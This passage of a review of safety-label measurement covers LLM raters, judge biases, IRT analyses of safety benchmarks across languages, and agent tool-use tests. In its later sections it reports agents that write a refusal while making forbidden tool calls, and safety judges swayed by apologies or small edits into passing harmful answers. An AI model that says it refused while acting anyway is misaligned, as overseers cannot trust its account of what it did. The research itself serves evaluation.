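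The model is within both margins, but the test also requires the result to be statistically significant. The standard error is 5 points. The model is only one standard error inside the crowd worker's margin, so it fails with that margin, though it would pass with the same percentages on 400 comments. It is three standard errors inside the expert's margin, so it passes there. The test then repeats the calculation for the other two people, with a correction for multiple tests, and the model can replace human raters if it passes against at least half of them.

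So the same labels can justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. That makes sense as a budget decision, since experts cost more. It would make less sense for a task like recognising instructions for making a weapon, where a project usually hires experts because mistakes are serious. A project can choose a smaller margin in such cases.

On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed their test with at least one style of prompt. But the test doesn't suit most crowdsourced data, because it requires each person to label many of the same items as the others. In the part of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus used in a later study, 7,912 people labelled about six comments each.

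That later study, by Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduces a version that doesn't need shared raters. It draws a random sample of items, takes three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates alpha again. After repeating this hundreds of times, it checks whether the mixed panel's agreement is lower by more than a margin. For panels of three, the margin is

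$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times (1-\alpha_{\text{human}})$$

If the all-human panel's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's may fall as low as 0.56. The model passes if the drop in alpha stays within this margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With each model's best prompt, this rose to 95, although trying several prompts also makes a model more likely to pass by luck.

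No model passed on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. People's alpha was 0.53, and the best mixed panel's was 0.51. That loss is smaller than the margin, so the best model failed because 300 comments left too much uncertainty, and more comments might change the result. Many other models did far worse, with panel alphas between 0.25 and 0.45. The label had three levels, like the corpus's overall hate speech question, where Sachdeva and Boudol's models agreed least with people. A correlation of 0.916 on the ranking of comments evidently does not guarantee that a model can replace a single rater on one question.

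The new test worked well on a set of photographs with known labels. It passed eight of the nine model set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But safety labels rarely come with known answers, and no test of this kind can detect a mistake that people and the model share. If both flag "Damn good reporting" because of the swearing, the model will pass easily.

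A pass also means little when human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations where the human alpha was below 0.05, a model that gave random labels passed in 62% to 92% of runs. It never passed when alpha was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### Minorities and natural disagreement

A model can pass by agreeing with the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different opinions. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, even if it was somewhat less accurate than that group's members. A model that faithfully followed a much smaller group rarely passed.

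They therefore propose running the test separately within each group of raters. On DICES-350, the smaller of the two DICES sets of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test pooled all 123 raters. Only one, Gemma-3-12B, passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. All these failures were narrow. With 13 tests, a good model can easily fail one by chance, so the result is a reason to collect more labels from Latinx raters before concluding that the models misjudge their views.

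This variant divides the raters into groups but not the comments. A model that was oversensitive only to comments about Muslims could still pass in every group if such comments were a small part of the sample. A team that cares about those comments could run the test on them alone, but would need roughly 100 of them with at least three human labels each.

A model can also make labels too consistent. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, adding the model increased the panel's agreement. This is useful if disagreement is mostly error, but in a study of how much people disagree about toxicity, it would remove some of the disagreement the study is meant to measure.

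Equivalence tests deal with this by requiring the model to be neither less nor more consistent than a person. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced each human rater in turn with a model and tested whether alpha rose or fell by less than a set margin. A small p-value here is evidence that the model and the people are alike, the reverse of the usual reading. The model passed on film ratings from MovieLens (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, a dataset of political claims (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result fails to show that the model was similar, but doesn't prove that it was different. Neither dataset contains safety labels.

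The version that Omar and colleagues designed needs much more data than their main test. A simulated model exactly as accurate as the human raters passed in only 7% of runs with 100 items and 52% with 300. Most projects that use a model to save money will probably not collect enough human labels to pass it.

### What safety judges respond to

All of these tests compare models with people, and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that this is a weak foundation. Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. But human scores often come from vague questions, and later researchers change the question when they give it to a model. For example, people rated fluency in a well-known set of news summaries from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Studies of LLM judges on the same data used scales of 1 to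 3 or 1 to 100, or asked which of two summaries was more fluent, and one study did not define fluency.

Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges mix up separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance, and that judges' explanations can sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached its verdict. Their paper is an argument based on selected studies, so it doesn't show how common these faults are.

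An experiment like Yue's with the word "you" can show what a judge responds to. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two chatbot answers was safer, after adding features unrelated to safety. One answer consisted of tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with secret chemicals. The altered version began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond, then gave the same tweets. The right verdict is a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference for apologies of 97%. Eight other judges had net preferences between 39% and 83%, and one, Command R, preferred answers without the apology.

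These figures show how consistent the preference was rather than how strong, since even a tiny preference can decide every case when two answers are otherwise identical. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different chatbots and added apologies to all of one chatbot's answers, its win rate changed by at most 15 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse a close comparison. The order of the answers had a larger effect, shifting one judge's results by 29 points. Making answers longer without changing their meaning had little effect.

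The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers don't describe current models. The more lasting result is that closer agreement with people didn't necessarily make a judge harder to fool. If safe answers in the human-labelled data usually contain apologies, a judge that looks only for apologies will agree closely with people, but it will fail when a chatbot apologises and then helps with a harmful request anyway. Chehbouni and colleagues cite another study in which small changes to harmful answers made a safety judge mark up to 100% of them as harmless.

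### When a model estimates opinion better than a few people

The strongest case for using models comes from asking them to predict a group's opinion instead of judging toxicity themselves. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked a model what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimate with the opinions of at least 50 members of each group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

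This is possible because a few labels are a poor guide to a group's average. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, the average of $k$ women's yes-or-no labels has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{k}}$$

which is 26 percentage points for three women and 20 for five. A model doesn't have to be very accurate to match that. With 20 women the error falls to 10 points, and it keeps falling, whereas asking the same model again barely helps because it tends to repeat its mistake. The finding is therefore most useful to projects that would otherwise rely on a handful of raters, which includes most of the datasets in the earlier sections.

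The models also predicted a group's opinion better than individual people did, even people who belonged to the group. This suggests that hiring one woman to speak for women in general is a bad way to find out what women think.

The advantage was smaller for some groups. When Amin and colleagues tested one model on DICES-350, its error grew as they combined more characteristics to define a group, and it was generally larger for less common racial groups. Some of this error may arise because narrower groups have fewer raters, which makes their measured averages less certain. But human guessers also did better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. A platform that wants to know where a minority's opinion differs from the majority's still has good reason to ask members of that minority.

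Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made the estimates worse. In their reasoning, the models shifted from predicting how many people would object to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. Sachdeva and Boudol gave their models the second task, so good results on the first don't contradict their findings. A model may predict fairly accurately how many women would object to a comment and still apply a different threshold when asked to label it. A project that needs a group's average opinion should therefore ask the model for that average directly, and record in the dataset that the number is a model's prediction of people's answers.

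## Safety scores compared across models and languages

Developers also use safety labels to measure the safety of language models. They send a chatbot several hundred harmful prompts, have a judge (usually another language model) label each response safe or unsafe, and publish the share of safe responses as a score. People then compare scores between chatbots, or between languages for the same chatbot. These comparisons need measurement invariance as much as comparisons between groups of comments do.

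### Chatbots as test-takers

Here the chatbots are the test-takers, a role that comments had in the hate speech studies, and each harmful prompt is an item. A chatbot passes an item if the judge labels its response safe. The two-parameter model from item response theory (IRT) can estimate each chatbot's safety and each prompt's difficulty from these labels. A prompt is difficult if many chatbots fail it, and the most difficult prompt is not necessarily the one that requests the most dangerous thing.

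Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted this model to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 chatbots responded safely more than 95% of the time, so their raw scores were hard to tell apart. The model separated them more clearly. Chatbots with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could be almost five units apart in estimated safety.

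That gap is less reliable than it seems. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts, so one of these chatbots gave about 43 unsafe responses and the other gave one. Near the top of the scale, a couple of mistakes by the judge could change a chatbot's ranking considerably.

On every benchmark, the estimated safety ranked the chatbots almost exactly as the raw scores did (rank correlation of at least 0.97). This agreement doesn't show that each benchmark measures a single property, because the estimate is roughly a weighted count of safe responses and would follow the raw score even if half the prompts measured one property and half another.

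### What a HarmBench score measures

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether the score from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five benchmarks, reflects a single property. They looked at the four benchmarks that plausibly measure whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. The 81 models passed 92% to 94% of the items on three of these, which left too little variation to analyse. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, distinguished between the models.

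Stewart and colleagues could use 398 HarmBench items. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests ("standard"), 99 put the request in a longer scenario ("contextual"), and 100 ask for copyrighted text. If a single tendency to refuse drives all the responses, one number per model should predict them about as well as three numbers, one for each kind of item.

To check this, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. The last column below converts each log-loss back into a typical probability, and the first row shows what guessing the pass rate every time would achieve:

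| Prediction | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---:|---:|
| 67% chance of a pass, every time | 0.634 | 53% |
| One dimension, two-parameter model | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, equal discrimination (Rasch) | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one per type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

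Three dimensions clearly beat one. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, and three dimensions did better in all five random splits of the responses. The 0.470 figure is a poor basis for comparison because the two-parameter model fit the training data worse than the Rasch model. That should never happen, since a two-parameter model can copy a Rasch model by giving every item the same discrimination, so the result points to a problem with the fitting. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) avoided the same software's method for two-parameter models because its starting assumptions overwhelmed the data.

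Much of the difference comes from the copyright items. A model's tendency to refuse standard requests correlated at 0.79 with its tendency to refuse contextual ones, but copyright correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues suggest, sensibly, that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training.

A quarter of the HarmBench score depends on copyright items rather than dangerous requests. Suppose one model passes 250 of the 298 dangerous requests and 17 of the 100 copyright items, while another passes 172 and 95. Both score 67%, but the first handles 84% of the dangerous requests safely and the second only 58%.

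Without the copyright items, separating standard from contextual requests still helped in all five splits, but only slightly. Log-loss fell from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome from about 75% to 76%. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the one-dimensional model in this comparison was the two-parameter kind that had fitted badly before.

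Stewart and colleagues also checked for differential item functioning (DIF) between developers. They used the Mantel–Haenszel test to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three bands of overall refusal. Among models with similar overall scores, pass rates on thirteen items differed significantly between the two companies. When the researchers matched models on standard, contextual and copyright scores separately, only one item still differed significantly.

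A safety score that combines different abilities can cause fair test items to be flagged as biased. If one company's models are better at withholding copyrighted text and another's are better at refusing everything else, two models with the same total score, one from each company, will differ on both kinds of item. Single items then look biased, even though each is fair when comparing models that are equally good at that kind of item.

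However, the drop from 13 to 1 depends on a strict cut-off, which allows only a 5% chance of any false alarm across all the items in a test. With an ordinary 5% cut-off for each item, the number of flags fell from 94 to 50, and chance would produce about 20. The narrower scores also come from the same items being tested, so they can hide real differences between the companies, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. Mixing explains a good part of the apparent DIF, but probably not all of it.

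This analysis uses HELM's version of HarmBench, in which a response passed only if two LLM judges both gave it full marks. Nobody has repeated the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring.

### The same prompts in ten languages

Comparing one chatbot's scores in two languages raises the same problem, because translation can change the prompt. MultiJail is a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 16 chatbots from five companies, most of them at four settings of randomness, making 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

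The usual measure is the share of unsafe responses in each language. A high share in Swahili could mean that the chatbot is less safe in Swahili, that all chatbots are, or that a few prompts changed in translation. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the chance of a safe response into separate terms:

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

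Here $\sigma(x)$ stands for $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the S-shaped curve of IRT, and $\alpha_i$ is the prompt's discrimination. The other terms are these:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | How safe configuration $j$ is in English |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer or less safe it is in language $L$ |
| $\beta_i$ | How difficult prompt $i$ is in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | Extra difficulty of language $L$, for every prompt |
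| $\tau_{iL}$ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |

For example, if $\alpha$ is 1, $\theta$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0, the chance of a safe response in English is 88%. If it falls to 73% in Swahili, the Swahili terms must together subtract 1. If the loss is all in $\delta$, the developer needs to improve the chatbot's safety in Swahili. If it is in $\tau$, which measures DIF, someone should check the translation of that prompt.

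As in other tests for DIF, the responses alone don't determine how to divide the loss, so Zhang and colleagues needed anchors, which here are prompts that work the same way in every language. They first discarded prompts that the chatbots handled safely more than 95% or less than 5% of the time, because such prompts carry little information. For the rest, they compared the fitted curve in English with the curve in each other language, and chose as anchors the 40 prompts whose curves differed least. The full model kept the anchors' $\tau$ very close to zero, and a penalty pulled the other prompts' $\tau$ towards zero unless the data strongly supported a gap.

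The anchors are better than the alternatives but far from perfect. A standard method for choosing anchors found no prompt that was stable in all ten languages. In a separate test, the 40 anchors had non-uniform DIF in an average of three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the rejected candidates.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated data in which half of the prompts had a gap. When as many prompts became easier as harder, only 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. When all the gaps went in the same direction, 60% were bad, which is worse than picking at random. When the mix of gaps resembled their estimate from the real data, 27% were bad. If translation into Javanese makes most prompts harder in the same way, this method could mistake the change for a property of the language.

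Earlier research had found chatbots less safe in languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Bengali. Most surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave more unsafe responses in English than in any other language tested, a result that doesn't depend on the anchors. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok's responses were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

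The count of 22 overstates the evidence, because four settings of one chatbot are nearly the same system. With one configuration per chatbot, English was the least safe language for six of 16 chatbots. DeepSeek's overall unsafe share was only about 3%, so the absolute differences between its languages must have been small. Still, English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, another multilingual benchmark. Eight Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern there and eight OpenAI configurations newly did, so the cause isn't specific to one company and one dataset.

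Zhang and colleagues tested whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the prompts. They had another model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's responses, which it found in 2.2% of them. They calculated that removing those responses would change the unsafe shares by less than one percentage point.

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali then rated 945 translations. They called 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, although the dataset was supposed to have professional-quality text in each language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but six of the 50 most extreme gaps came from serious mistranslations. Several of these mistranslations turned a harmful request into a harmless question, yet the judge labelled more of the responses unsafe than in English. An answer to a harmless question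 should be safe, so some of those labels may be wrong.

Even perfectly translated prompts sometimes had large gaps. The native speakers reviewed 30 of these with extreme gaps and judged that 12 involved an idea that was foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening there. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common this is.

### One dimension or several?

Zhang and colleagues found that safety is mostly one-dimensional, meaning that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others. Stewart and colleagues rejected a single dimension for HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and settled on three dimensions. The studies differ in almost every respect that matters:

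| | Zhang and colleagues | Stewart and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 315 harmful prompts in ten languages | 398 items from HarmBench, 100 of them about copyright | 5,067 items from eight benchmarks |
| Models in this analysis | 61 configurations of 16 models, all closed | 81 models, open and closed | 134 models, open and closed |
| Criterion | Largest dimension at least three times the next | Prediction of hidden responses | Fit of a factor model to eight benchmark scores |
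| Result | One dominant dimension (ratio 7.37) | More than one | Three, explaining 77% of the variation |

Different criteria explain much of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues counted results as one-dimensional if the largest eigenvalue (the amount of variation along a dimension) was more than three times the second largest. HarmBench's three dimensions would also pass that rule, because their correlations of 0.785, 0.451 and 0.603 give eigenvalues of 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19, and a ratio of 3.9. Standard and contextual requests alone would have a ratio of 8.3, higher than MultiJail's.

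The same data can have one dominant dimension and still have more than one dimension. Zhang and colleagues' rule is useful for checking whether a single score gives a rough ranking. Stewart and colleagues' test is better for checking whether that score leaves out something systematic, even if it is small.

How one-dimensional a benchmark looks also depends on its items. MultiJail covers 18 types of harm, but nearly every item tests whether the chatbot declines to help. XSafety's items are more varied and include attempts to hijack the chatbot's instructions. Its ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. The pool of configurations probably also helped MultiJail look one-dimensional. The Grok configurations had unsafe shares of up to 28%, while no other configuration exceeded 12%, and when one group does worse on almost every item, scores on the items become correlated.

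Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the widest range of items, so unsurprisingly they found more dimensions. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

The evidence is strongest for refusal strictness. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging HarmBench with OR-Bench-Hard would hide differences in strictness. A chatbot that refuses everything would score 100% on HarmBench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, and one that answers everything would score the reverse, so both would average 50%.

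The "contextual harm" factor is more doubtful. It combines AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, a test about health questions. Of the eight benchmarks, only these two score responses by searching for particular strings. The other six use trained models or LLM judges. AdvBench and Health-ORSC may therefore group together because they share a scoring method. Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty. Rescoring both benchmarks with an LLM judge would show whether they still form a factor.

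Even the number of factors is uncertain. One standard check on the eight scores supported two factors rather than three, as did one criterion in a separate analysis of individual items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude only that there are "at least two" factors, and they say that the factor names are summaries, not validated constructs. Their main analysis also assumes that each benchmark measures one thing, which Stewart and colleagues dispute for HarmBench. However, the two studies didn't use quite the same items, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept only 296 of HarmBench's 400.

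Together, the studies support using one score for how readily models refuse direct requests for harmful help, at least to rank models whose scores are far apart. They don't support including truthfulness, copyright and unnecessary refusals in that score. A leaderboard could use the same data to publish separate scores for those.

### Labels that shift with the language

A comparison between languages can also mislead when the judge or classifier scores the same content differently in each language. *Toxic Bias* machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that closes this month. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English.

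Translating Italian tweets with the same program barely changed their scores, which suggests that the German scores didn't fall just because machine translation softened the insults. A few exact values, repeated to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all the German scores, which also suggests a fault. According to *Toxic Bias*, a platform that used one threshold for both languages would have moderated about four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translation. A researcher could have wrongly concluded from the same scores that Germans are unusually rude.

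The evidence on other languages is thinner. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 hateful sentences from English into five languages. The average score was higher in German and Portuguese, but Hindi did not stand out. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual chatbot, tested ordinary text by translating prompts that Perspective had scored as non-toxic in English. It found about 5% more toxic prompts in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in ten other languages. The paper attributes this to changes in Perspective over time, which could explain why prompts chosen as non-toxic no longer were, but not why four languages stood out. Both Hindi results may be right, because a classifier can be too strict with harmless sentences and still score hateful ones normally.

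Teams that translate a safety benchmark usually keep the English labels. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested whether those labels still hold by having a language model label each prompt as harmful or benign without seeing its other versions. The model gave the translation and the original the same label in 92.6% of cases, but 6.7% of the prompts it called harmful in English became benign in translation. If all of those changes were real, a benchmark that kept the English labels would penalize chatbots for answering harmless prompts. But the model agreed with the dataset's own labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts, so some of the changes are probably its own mistakes, and only human labels could show how many.

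An LLM judge's errors can distort a low failure rate more than its agreement with people suggests. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people checked 185 responses from a multilingual evaluation. The main LLM judge agreed with their final verdict about refusal on 182 responses and about unsafe help on 178, or 96%. Six of its seven errors about unsafe help were false alarms. The reported kappa of 0.78 implies that the two people found 15 responses unsafe and the judge found 20, a third too many. If false alarms were more common in one language than in another, the chatbot would look less safe in the language with more of them.

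Judges may also disagree about which responses are safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that one judge, Haiku, marked most responses in one category as unsafe on the grounds that chatbots shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while other judges were more lenient. These disagreements all occurred in English. Translation adds to the disagreement in some languages. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the same 9,450 responses, and their safe-or-unsafe verdicts differed more often in Javanese (16%) than in English (9.5%).

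Weak chatbots cause a further problem because they often produce nonsense in languages they handle poorly. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports how GPT-4o labelled the MultiJail responses of Llama 3 8B, a small model. In Swahili, it labelled 88 responses safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The failure rate is 41% if the invalid responses count as harmless and 59% if they are excluded. English had no invalid responses, so this choice also changes the gap between the two languages.

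A "non-harmful" label can also hide a model's failure to understand or answer the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examined non-harmful responses from four small models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model either gave the language as an excuse for not answering or failed to produce a usable answer. A better model might understand the request and comply, so these responses are poor evidence of safety. The problem seems to matter much less for strong chatbots, judging by how rarely Grok's responses showed incomprehension.

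Translated ability tests show how much change in item difficulty to expect even when nobody disputes the right answer. Dhar and colleagues gave about 100 open models two such tests and looked for differential item functioning (DIF), where an item's difficulty shifts relative to English after allowing for each language's general difficulty. On school maths problems, an average of 48.3% of the items they tested had significant DIF. On multiple-choice questions across many subjects, the average was 31.8%, ranging from 21% to 69% depending on the language. Swahili had the highest rate on the multiple-choice test and tied with Telugu for the highest on the maths test.

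These percentages depend on the choice of anchors and on how many models took the test, so they can't be compared directly with Zhang and colleagues' gaps. But if almost half of the math problems in a set can change difficulty when translated, prompts whose harmfulness depends on slang or local law are unlikely to be more stable.

Rankings were much more stable across languages than single items, because shifts in both directions partly cancel out over many items. Dhar and colleagues used a one-parameter statistical model to choose half of the items in one language, then compared the ranking from those items with the full ranking in another language. For models not used to choose the items, the typical rank correlation was 0.95 on the maths problems and 0.88 on the multiple-choice questions. A translated test is therefore more trustworthy for finding which of several chatbots is best in Swahili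 than for measuring how much worse one chatbot is in Swahili than in English.

### Few chatbots, and many of them related

A more general objection to all of these studies is that they cover few language models, and many of those are closely related. Psychologists usually fit such statistical models to thousands of people who took a test independently. Here there are 81 or 134 language models, often fewer than there are items. Models from one company share training data and methods, and 36 of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' list belong to the Qwen family. Nobody drew the models at random from a population of chatbots, and it's not clear what that population would be.

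Estimates of an item's discrimination, meaning how well it separates models, are unstable when there are few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves at random and picked the 25 HarmBench items that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their discrimination. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%, which is usable, but a researcher who relied on the default settings would have trusted many items that had done well only by chance.

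Similarities between models from the same developer cause a different error. A significance test treats 11 Anthropic models as 11 independent pieces of evidence, but if they all acquired the same behavior from a shared training process, they are closer to one. Stewart and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the DIF they found between developers. Their comparison describes those 32 models, and the same items may not separate the two companies' next releases.

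The objection matters less when the question is only about the models in the pool. Anyone choosing between two chatbots on a leaderboard needs accurate scores for those two, whether or not they represent chatbots in general. Related models can also behave quite differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated that a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of the model pairs in their pool on at least one benchmark.

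Safety results are harder to apply to a new company's models. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding some of their data and predicting which of the hidden responses would be safe. They scored each method by the chance that it rated a safe response higher than an unsafe one. When they hid a random fifth of the responses, their prediction model scored 0.94 and the best simple method scored 0.89. When they hid a whole language, their model scored 0.88, while methods that relied on each language's past results did no better than chance. But when they hid a whole family of chatbots, their model scored 0.83, which was worse than the 0.86 they got by averaging how often the other chatbots had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language.

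## Text labels applied to actions and to other deployment contexts

All of these scores describe what a chatbot writes. Companies also use language models as agents, which can read files, send messages or move money by calling tools. A tool call is a short structured instruction that other software carries out.

In a chat, a refusal usually means no harm was done, because the reply is the model's only output. But an agent can write "I can't help with that" after it has already made the harmful tool call.

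It may also be hard to tell from the text whether an action is harmful. Suppose a hospital's agent emails a patient's records to Dr Lee. This is routine if Dr Lee is treating the patient, but a serious breach if the patient withdrew consent yesterday or the address belongs to someone else. A rater who sees only a polite request and a polite reply can't tell which it is. Perspective's comment scores also lacked context, but here the missing facts may be in a permissions database that no reader of the conversation sees.

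### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether refusals in text extend to actions. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Most requests were for something forbidden, such as confidential patient records. They analyzed 17,420 runs, including 3,887 with legitimate requests.

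A program checks each run against fixed rules and labels it action-safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. A run is text-safe if the model's final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers planted in the tools. A GAP case is a run that is text-safe but not action-safe. A model that never refuses has no GAP cases, so a low GAP rate doesn't show that a model is safe.

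Some runs included instructions to verify that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal instead of calling tools. Even with these safety-reinforced instructions, models refused in the text but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 that paired these instructions with a harmful request.

A model can refuse in text and still make a forbidden tool call, so a refusal label may not carry over to the model's actions. Under the safety-reinforced instructions, 1.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's text-safe runs and 31.3% of DeepSeek V3.2's included a forbidden call. Under the instructions that encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's text-safe runs did.

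The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on the share of action-safe runs:

| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The gap between a model's best and worst result ranges from 21 percentage points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2. A model's safety score under one set of instructions may therefore poorly predict its safety in a product with different instructions.

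Oddly, DeepSeek made fewer calls of every kind when encouraged to use tools. This improved its action-safe rate, because a run without calls is automatically action-safe. Claude's lead has a similar explanation, since it made no calls in 74% of its neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models' action-safe rates were all between 11% and 24%. But excluding runs without calls is unfair to a cautious model, because making no call may be the right response to a forbidden request. To distinguish caution from inactivity, researchers also need to measure how often each model uses its tools for legitimate requests.

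### How solid the GAP cases are

Cartagena and Teixeira detected refusals by searching for patterns such as "I cannot". When GPT-5.2 judged a subset of runs, its labels matched the pattern search 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 mismatches, the search had missed a refusal, which would make the GAP rates too low.

They may also be too high, because in a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and notified the model. A model that then wrote "I cannot access those records" may only have been reporting the block. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts statements of inability separately from refusals on grounds of harm, but a search for "I cannot" could match both.

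The published rates imply roughly 1,000 GAP cases across all three sets of instructions. About half came from the one-third of runs with blocking. Blocking kept personal data out of the final messages, which made more of them text-safe. It didn't affect the other 511 cases, which made up about 6% of the harmful-request runs without blocking.

The order of events also matters because the text label applies only to the model's last message, which comes after all its tool calls. A model might look up a record, notice that it is confidential, and then refuse to reveal it. In a real hospital, the lookup could already be a breach, but a smaller one than publishing the record. The order of events can't explain every case, because in some of GPT-5.2's runs the message had placeholders for sensitive data while the tool calls contained the real values.

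The simulated tools returned all their data without a login or permission check. The study therefore measures what models attempt, and a real system would stop some of those attempts. The rules for forbidden calls also flagged 3.8% of the runs with legitimate requests. The rate for DeepSeek was 14.2%.

### What a refusal in chat still predicts

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the problem of timing by testing chat and tool use in separate runs. They wrote matched versions of 384 harmful requests and gave them to five open models. The last column of this table follows from their published rates:

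| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call if refused in chat | Unsafe call if not refused in chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat gives some information about whether a model will make an unsafe call. Llama was about half as likely to make one if it had refused the same request in chat, but the difference for Command R is small enough to be chance. Even where the chat label is informative, between a tenth and a half of the refused requests still led to an unsafe call, which is far too many to skip testing the actions.

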